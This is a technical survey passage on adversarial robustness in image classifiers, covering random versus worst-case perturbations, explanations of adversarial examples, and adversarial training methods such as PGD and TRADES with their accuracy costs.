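Casadio and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real networks. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, then drew random points from the ball around each image. At more than 98% of these points, the networks gave the correct class a probability above a fixed threshold of about one half, which is a slightly stricter test than correct classification. They also used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no point in the ball causes an error. For the networks with ordinary training, it proved this for only 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs. Casadio and colleagues call the high scores from random sampling deceptive, because sampling in a space with so many dimensions misses the errors that are harder to find.

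The ordering holds for true robust accuracy, but not necessarily for an estimate of it. Casadio and colleagues point out that an attack program can fail on an input where random sampling finds an error. Measured accuracy under attack can therefore be higher than measured accuracy under random noise from the same set. If the difference is larger than chance can explain, the attack is too weak, because the network cannot do better in the worst case than on average.

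### Fog and other changes outside the ball

The proof compares a minimum and an average over the same set. But in practice, people often compare robust accuracy in a small norm ball with accuracy under fog, blur or rotation, and most of these changes lie outside the ball. If fog lightens a pixel from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is about 13 times the usual limit of 8/255. When a picture rotates slightly, a pixel at a sharp edge can turn from black to white, which is the largest change possible. Even faint noise usually moves an image outside the ball. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is hard to see, but on average it changes about five of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by more than 8/255.

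Whether a change lies inside the ball also depends on the norm. Adding 0.02 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image keeps the image within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, but the same change has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.1, more than twice the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that Croce and colleagues use.

When the foggy images lie outside the balls, neither standard implies the other. A network can be correct throughout the ball around every test image and wrong on every foggy image, so that its robust accuracy is perfect and its accuracy in fog is zero. Another network can have perfect accuracy in fog but no robust accuracy, because it is wrong at one point in every ball. "Stricter" therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated set of perturbations. If S contains both the ball and the fog patterns, robust accuracy over S cannot exceed accuracy in fog.

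In practice, adversarial robustness and accuracy under natural perturbation often improve together. Croce and colleagues tested networks trained for adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. These networks tended to do significantly better than an ordinary network, particularly when trained with ℓ2 perturbations. Among the robust networks, robust accuracy also correlated with accuracy on corrupted images and on newly collected ones. Networks with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, which may explain part of this correlation. The result is still good evidence that training for robustness in the ball can help outside it, although the definition of adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee this.

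Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness in a norm ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they consider it almost certain that a network without norm-ball robustness will also fail against realistic attacks. This would follow logically if the realistic attacker could make every change in the ball. An attacker who can only cover part of a road sign cannot make small changes to every pixel, so for that attacker the claim rests on experience with networks rather than on the definition of robustness.

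### When benign corruption is formally the same

According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, researchers commonly separate adversarial from natural robustness by the source of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues cite a German standard that treats adversarial robustness as a security issue and corruption robustness as a safety issue. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, remark that in formal analysis, benign corruption, such as that caused by weather or signal noise, does not differ from an adversarial example.

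They are right about any corruption that lies inside the set under analysis, because a proof that covers every point of a ball covers each point whether noise or an attacker produced it. For example, if a camera's sensor noise never changes a value by more than two grey levels, a proof for changes of up to eight levels covers it.

The remark also holds if we describe the corruption as a set and require the correct label for every member. Wang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car that must keep its label under every rotation of up to five degrees. In the general definition by Dreossi and colleagues, only the set of allowed inputs has to change, while the limit on distance and the condition for what counts as a failure can keep their form. Wang and colleagues also describe attempts to verify networks in this way against changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

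The equivalence does not hold for how often errors occur. Meng and colleagues say that a worst-case analysis does not show what percentage of inputs an attacker could compromise. Likewise, a failed proof for a single image does not show whether one fog pattern in a million causes an error or nearly all do. That difference matters to the operator of a delivery van, though it may not matter to an attacker.

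Gaussian noise is unbounded and can in principle turn any picture into almost any other, so no classifier can be right under every possible draw. The worst-case test has to use a set S that contains most draws but not all. If, for every image, 99% of the noise falls within S and robust accuracy over S is 70%, then accuracy under the noise is at least 0.99 × 70% = 69.3%. A worst-case proof can therefore give a useful guarantee about natural noise, provided someone has checked how much of the noise S covers.

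### Reasons to demand the worst case

Being stricter does not by itself make a standard worth requiring. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of AI safety benchmarks, lists the contrast between corner cases and average cases among arguments that do little to show whether adversarial robustness is a useful area of safety research. The justification for requiring worst-case robustness has to rest on how inputs arise in use.

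Adversarial robustness assumes that an attacker chooses the input, so even a very rare error can occur every time. Suppose a fraction q of inputs comes from attackers who always find a harmful change if there is one. If accuracy is A on the other inputs and robust accuracy is R, overall accuracy is (1 − q)A + qR. For A = 99%, R = 0% and q = 1%, this is about 98%. That looks harmless, but every attack succeeds, which is a serious failure for a classifier such as a malware detector, because people install it to stop attacks.

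One objection is that many systems have no such attackers. Carlini and colleagues concede that people may have little financial reason to deceive self-driving cars with altered road signs, although papers often cite this threat. Attackers may also have easier methods than searching for tiny changes to an image. The assumption that such attackers exist is much more plausible for spam and malware, where people profit from deceiving the classifier.

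The next premise is that attackers repeat what works. An attacker who finds one file that passes a detector can send it to thousands of targets, so the effort of a long search hardly matters. Once somebody notices the file, a defender can easily recognise and block identical copies. But blocking does not help the targets that already received it, and the attacker can search again for a different file. Repetition is a serious threat where errors go unnoticed for a long time, but less so where a person promptly checks the results.

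Attackers can also share what they find. If many companies use the same network, an input that fools it at one company fools it at all of them. Sharing is less reliable across different networks, because the smallest changes that fool one often fail to transfer to another, as in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. However, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, published in February 2026, concludes that attacks without access to a network's internals, including those that rely on transfer, now cause errors on ImageNet at rates approaching those of white-box attacks.

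Optimisation can have the same effect as an attack, even when nobody intends harm. Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict the strength of a machine part and has a program search for the design with the highest predicted strength. If the network greatly overrates one design in 10,000, a randomly chosen design is almost certainly fine. But a program that tries 50,000 random designs has about a 99% chance of trying at least one that the network greatly overrates, and it will probably select such a design because it keeps the one with the highest prediction.

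The same concern arises when one AI system evaluates another's outputs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists protection against attacks from other AI systems as a benefit of robustness research. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that the vulnerability of all current machine-learning systems poses serious problems for existing proposals to align AI with its developers' aims.

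The objection to the argument from optimisation is that it gives a good reason to care about worst-case errors but a weak reason to measure them only in small norm balls. A search program need not stay within eight grey levels of a test image, or within any small distance of a known design. It can move to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where robustness in a small ball guarantees nothing. The engineer can also test the chosen design before building it and correct the network if the prediction was wrong.

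Carlini and colleagues add a reason that applies even when a system will face no attackers or optimisers in use. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails. It is much stronger evidence of reliability if a determined attacker cannot make the system fail. How much this matters depends on how often the system is used and how serious an error would be. At a depot that reads 100,000 parcel labels a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur about once in 27 years and delay one parcel. A service that classifies ten billion items a day would have about ten such failures daily.

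## Why networks that withstand noise fail against chosen perturbations

The effects of random changes to an image mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that all shift the network's output in the same direction. Even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, shows how large the difference can be.

### Random and chosen changes to a linear score

Take a two-class classifier whose input is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results and a constant, and chooses the first class if the total is positive. For a picture of the first class, this total is the margin. Suppose the margin is 10 and each value may change by up to ε = 8/255.

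In the first case, noise moves every value up or down by exactly ε, at random. Each value changes the score by +ε or −ε with equal probability. These changes average zero and their variances add up, so the total change in the score has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A margin of 10 is 5.75 standard deviations, so the noise causes an error about once in 200 million draws.

An attacker instead lowers every value with a weight of +1 and raises every value with a weight of −1. All 3,072 changes reduce the score, which falls by 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4. Moving each value by just 10/3,072, or about 0.83/255, would bring the margin to zero, and any larger change would cause an error. If the image file stores only whole grey levels, the attacker can cause an error by changing 2,551 of the values by one level each.

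For general weights w₁, …, wₙ, the same noise shifts the score with a standard deviation of ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂. The worst change shifts it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The worst change is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large as a typical random one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖w‖₁ = 1·|w₁| + … + 1·|wₙ| ≤ √n · ‖w‖₂,

so the ratio is at most √n, which is 55.4 for n = 3,072. It reaches √n when all weights have the same size, and it is 1 when the classifier uses a single pixel. Weights drawn from a normal distribution give about 0.8√n, or 44.

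This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. They pointed out that a linear model with enough inputs is also vulnerable, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the non-linearity of neural networks. But having many inputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile, because the margin can also grow with the number of inputs. If every pixel contributed 0.1 to the margin, the total would be 307, and the worst change would still leave it at about 211. The √n ratio explains why chosen changes do so much more harm than random ones of the same size, but not why margins are so small that a few grey levels can erase them.

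### How far the ratio carries over to deep networks

A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest point of this boundary. If the boundary is flat, a step in a random direction in n-dimensional input space moves towards it by only about 1/√n of the step's length, so crossing it takes a step about √n times as long as r. A deep network's boundary can be curved, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out when the √n ratio still holds.

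Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who is restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions but can choose the best direction within it. This attacker needs a change of about √(n/m) · r. With 1% of the dimensions, the change is only ten times r, the smallest adversarial change, and may still be imperceptible. They built one perturbation entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various positions and sizes. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

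For curved boundaries, they proved the same relation up to constant factors, if the curvature is small enough. The permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to m/n, so the condition is hardest to meet for a single random direction. They tested the relation on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. The average distance was within 10% of the prediction for subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. They did not report results for smaller subspaces, so the comparison does not cover pure noise, which corresponds to a single random direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later extended the theory to more kinds of noise.

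In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial changes with random noise. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and found a small adversarial change for about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images. When the random changes were up to five times as long as the adversarial one, only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. At up to ten times the length, 41% were. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 49 times as many input values, only 2.5% were misclassified at ten times the length.

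These results confirm a large gap, but not the exact ratio. If the boundary were flat and lay at the distance the attack found, random perturbations ten times that length should have made the network misclassify only about 0.003% of the CIFAR-10 images. More were misclassified, so either the boundary curves around the images, which lets random directions reach it sooner, or the attack overestimated the distance to it.

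Other measurements show that the flat boundary is an approximation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumed that a network is nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crosses several linear pieces of the network, more than a random path does. The network is therefore not exactly linear along that path, but it can still be nearly linear overall if the pieces are similar.

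*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's decision boundary is more curved in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions that each lead to a nearby error. The distance to the error grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. Adversarial examples therefore fill large continuous regions, unlike the rational numbers to which Szegedy and colleagues had compared them.

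### What errors in noise imply about nearby errors

Strong enough noise does cause errors. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 per pixel changes the score of the linear classifier above by an amount with a standard deviation of 5.54, so the classifier mislabels an input with a margin of 10 about 3.6% of the time. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used such error rates to predict the distance from an input to the nearest error.

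Let d be the ℓ2 distance from an image to a flat boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. An error occurs when the image moves more than d towards it. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

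d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the error rate μ is 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has length σ√n = 5.54, about 24 times d. In three dimensions, its typical length would be only 0.17, so an error at distance 0.23 would not be surprising.

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
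|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Even a very large reduction in the error rate under noise moves the nearest error only a little further from the image. To be correct throughout the usual ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around the image, a linear classifier would have to fail on fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies of it.

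The formula is exact only for a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies it 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with repeated gradient steps. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack targeting any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error when it is based on the rate of only one kind of error.

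Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for every classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. But the inequality applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean image may be further from any error. For example, an MNIST network trained for robustness withstands larger adversarial changes to clean digits than an ordinary network does, but it does no better in noise.

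For Gaussian noise, the two standards measure the same set of errors in different ways. Accuracy in noise depends on how much of the space around an image the errors fill, while adversarial robustness depends on how close the nearest error is. In high dimensions, errors can fill very little of that space and still come very close to the image. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail, also reduced errors in noise on CIFAR-10. Training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness.

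The link does not extend to every natural perturbation. Under the most severe contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy in fog.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ford and colleagues explain why nearby errors are unsurprising in a network that fails in noise, but not why training produces such a network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to patterns in the data that do predict the label but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

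Here, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker changes every input in the worst allowed way, so that E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] is positive. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

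The score of the linear classifier can be such a feature. Suppose it averages +10 for one class and −10 for the other, and that the pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The score then has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the classifier is right on 99.98% of images. Yet an attacker can reverse the sign of the score by moving each value by about one grey level. Real pixels are not independent, but the example shows why training for accuracy favours a feature that adds up very weak evidence from thousands of pixels. The random variation largely cancels, and ordinary training does not penalise the feature's fragility.

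To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the adversarial perturbations point to the right class:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class t for each training image. In one version, t is drawn at random from all classes. In the other, a fixed rule assigns it, for example "dog" for every cat.
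3. Alter the image slightly until the network labels it t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t. To a person, it looks like the original with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, with a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
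| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with the fixed rule is stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from what people see would call cats "dog" and be wrong on nearly every test image. The new network was right on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

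This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one can reverse it in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network.

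The opposite experiment used images that contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave a network some robustness, but this evidence has since weakened. In a replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirmed that networks learn from the relabelled sets. But at ε = 8/255, it reports a robust accuracy of only 2.0% for the network with ordinary training on the "robust" images, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

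### Objections and replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that a classifier could learn from visible features in the set with random labels. These features start out unrelated to the labels, so even a slight push towards the target class can make them weakly informative. A linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features, trained on this set, reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When trained on the set with the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result but not the 43.7% result.

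*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Its method attacks one network while keeping the predictions of ten others correct. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while images from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the non-transferring images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

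Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. It had still been robust after a single pass through the training data, so the vulnerability here comes from overfitting to wrong labels.

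In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and that fixing a network's other faults will not remove them. They add that a new network learns nothing from perturbations that do not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether non-robust features are useful beyond training with labels. They built images that keep mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier and used them to train networks by methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 31% of the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary images. The corresponding figure for robust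 features was 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. That is a good reason to doubt that these features capture much about what an image shows. It matters less for explaining why classifiers trained on labels are vulnerable, because those classifiers can use the shortcuts.

The results of the relabelling experiment also vary by task. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) adapted the experiment to networks that only decide whether an input belongs to one known class, and found that nonrobust features did not always help.

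### Directions in which the data never vary

Geometric accounts attribute this failure to the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added input directions that carry no information by spreading out the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and filling the gaps with a constant value. In their main experiment, these fillers made up 24 of every 25 input values and raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 90.47% to 95.63%. Accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but rose to 86.25% when they reset the fillers to their constant value after the attack. The attack had therefore worked almost entirely through the fillers.

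The proposed mechanism is plausible. The fillers never change during training, so training does not penalise a network whose loss rises steeply when they change. Attacks follow the steepest slope and therefore change the fillers. Bai and colleagues present this as the geometric reason why higher accuracy comes with lower robustness, but their comparison gives little support for that, because the ordinary ResNet-18 already had an accuracy of only 0.01% under AutoAttack and so had almost no robustness to lose. The 86.25% figure also does not show that the reset is a working defence, because the attacker did not take the reset into account. An attacker who did could have changed only the original pixels.

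Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of input space that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples for each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 20 or fewer. They argue that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, every image must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

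The correlation is informative, but a high measured dimension may partly result from every point lying near the region, which is what the dimension is supposed to explain. When a small change to any noise image is enough to reach the "cat" region, the resulting samples remain almost as varied as the original noise. The simplified model, which treats the regions as ellipsoids, also gives a typical distance of about 7 between a random point and a full-dimensional region. This is far larger than adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images.

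Image resolution also affects how large a perturbation must be to cause an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attacked networks trained on the same kinds of pictures at different resolutions. On a set of food photographs, the typical change per pixel needed to cause an error fell by a factor of 2.4 as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per side. But the total ℓ2 length of the change grew by a factor of about 2.6, because there were 39 times as many pixels. Whether networks become more fragile at higher resolution therefore depends on the norm used to measure the change.

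### Which explanations compete

Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The √n ratio shows why noise does so much less harm than a chosen change of the same size. Ford and colleagues connect the error rate under noise with the distance to the nearest error. Ilyas and colleagues suggest why training produces such errors. Their non-robust features can work the same way as the linear score that adds up thousands of weak signals.

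Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a change to one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and presents this as a complement to other explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause. Gorton and Lewis could control robustness in toy models by changing the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they showed only the reverse effect, that adversarial training changes superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

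The explanations compete when one is presented as the main cause, and the relabelling experiment can separate two of them. If a new network can learn the target class from the perturbations well enough to recognize it in ordinary images, the perturbations contain useful features; otherwise, they exploit a fault in the particular network attacked. New networks do learn the target class from standard attacks on CIFAR-10 but not from Nakkiran's attack, so the same kind of network has both weaknesses. The filler pixels of Bai and colleagues also exploit a fault, since a value that never changes cannot predict a label.

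This distinction affects which remedies might work. Nakkiran's network on black and white images would have stayed robust if training had stopped early. But stopping early would not prevent a network trained only for accuracy from using a faint pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs, because using the pattern improves accuracy.

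## Training for the stricter standard and what it costs

Ordinary training keeps any faint pattern that improves accuracy, however easily an attacker can reverse it, so a remedy has to change what training optimises. In adversarial training, a program attacks the network throughout training and updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

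min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause while the weights θ stay fixed, so finding it means attacking the network. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst loss as small as possible on average. If the worst cross-entropy loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every change in S, so the image counts towards robust accuracy.

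### One step of adversarial training

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, start from a random point in the norm ball around it.
3. Take a small step with the fast gradient sign method, and bring any pixel value that has left the ball back to the edge.
4. Repeat step 3 several times without changing the weights.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and update the weights to lower the loss.

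The attack in steps 2 to 4 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of eight grey levels and seven steps of two levels each. A pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 107, then to 109, which the program cuts back to 108.

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient at the worst point gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting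 points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. This is good evidence that another gradient attack would not do much better, though they acknowledge that it cannot rule out rare points with a far higher loss.

The method needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large radius, the networks had no robustness against PGD. Their smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although the same designs were accurate after ordinary training. A wide ResNet did much better on CIFAR-10, with 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. But its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

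Most of the computing time goes into the attack. Each attack step runs the image through the network and computes a gradient, so a seven-step attack means eight such passes per weight update instead of one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computing time for a ten-step version at nine times that of ordinary training. A one-step attack only doubles the computing time, but it can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network withstands the one-step attack but fails against PGD. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list both this failure and the training time among the method's main problems. Some of the faster methods they describe start each attack from the perturbation found for the same image in the previous pass through the data.

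### TRADES and the error near the decision boundary

An attack can succeed on two kinds of input: those that the network already gets wrong, and those that it gets right but that lie close to its decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this into an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

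Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but that some change within ε can push across the decision boundary. If a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and keeps the correct label under every change within ε for 65 of them, its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 25% and its robust error is 35%.

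Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term compares the network's output on the original image with the correct label. The second compares its output on the original with its output on the worst altered image x′ in the ball. The method of Mądry and colleagues instead compares the output on x′ with the correct label. Since the second term does not use the label, it also works on unlabelled images. The attack that finds x′ has to start slightly away from x, because the difference between the two outputs is smallest at x itself and the gradient there is zero.

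The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. If the weight is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every image, since its boundary error is zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several weights in between:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
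| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight that TRADES puts on robustness from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, raising it from 0.1 to 5 reduces clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but TRADES had about 2 points lower clean accuracy.

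### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The identity does not imply a conflict, since both kinds of error could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which they cannot both be zero. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. The classifier that is always right on unaltered inputs fails on all of them under attack, because every number is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that ignores the input is right half the time, with or without an attack. But the attacker in this example can change an input's true class, so the example mainly shows that the radius is too large for the task.

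In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification task in which each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

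Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same change moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged, so the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

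No way of combining the features gives both 99% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy:

1. In 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so in at least four-fifths of them it follows the weak features against the strong one.
2. In the other 95% of inputs, the attacker can shift the weak features towards the wrong label and leave the strong one alone. The result has exactly the same distribution as the conflicting inputs in step 1.
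3. The classifier therefore again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and this time they are wrong. It stays right on at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of all inputs.

The full proof also includes the remaining 5% of inputs and gives the same limit. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most e·p/(1 − p). More training data would not help, because the most accurate possible classifier for this task relies on the weak features. In experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it with the full training sets.

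Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are far enough apart to avoid this conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 grey levels, while the usual attack radius is eight. In three other collections, the smallest distance was also at least three times the attack radius, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

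If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be right throughout the ball of radius r around each input by choosing the class of the nearest input. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so an image altered by 0.031 is within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other. Yang and colleagues point out that the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues do not meet this condition, because the two classes overlap.

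The proof is valid, but it requires separation across all possible inputs, which a measurement on a dataset cannot establish. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the artificial distribution above. The closest two inputs of opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, about 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, but on new inputs no classifier with 99% accuracy can have robust accuracy above 19%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but they consider separation a realistic assumption for images.

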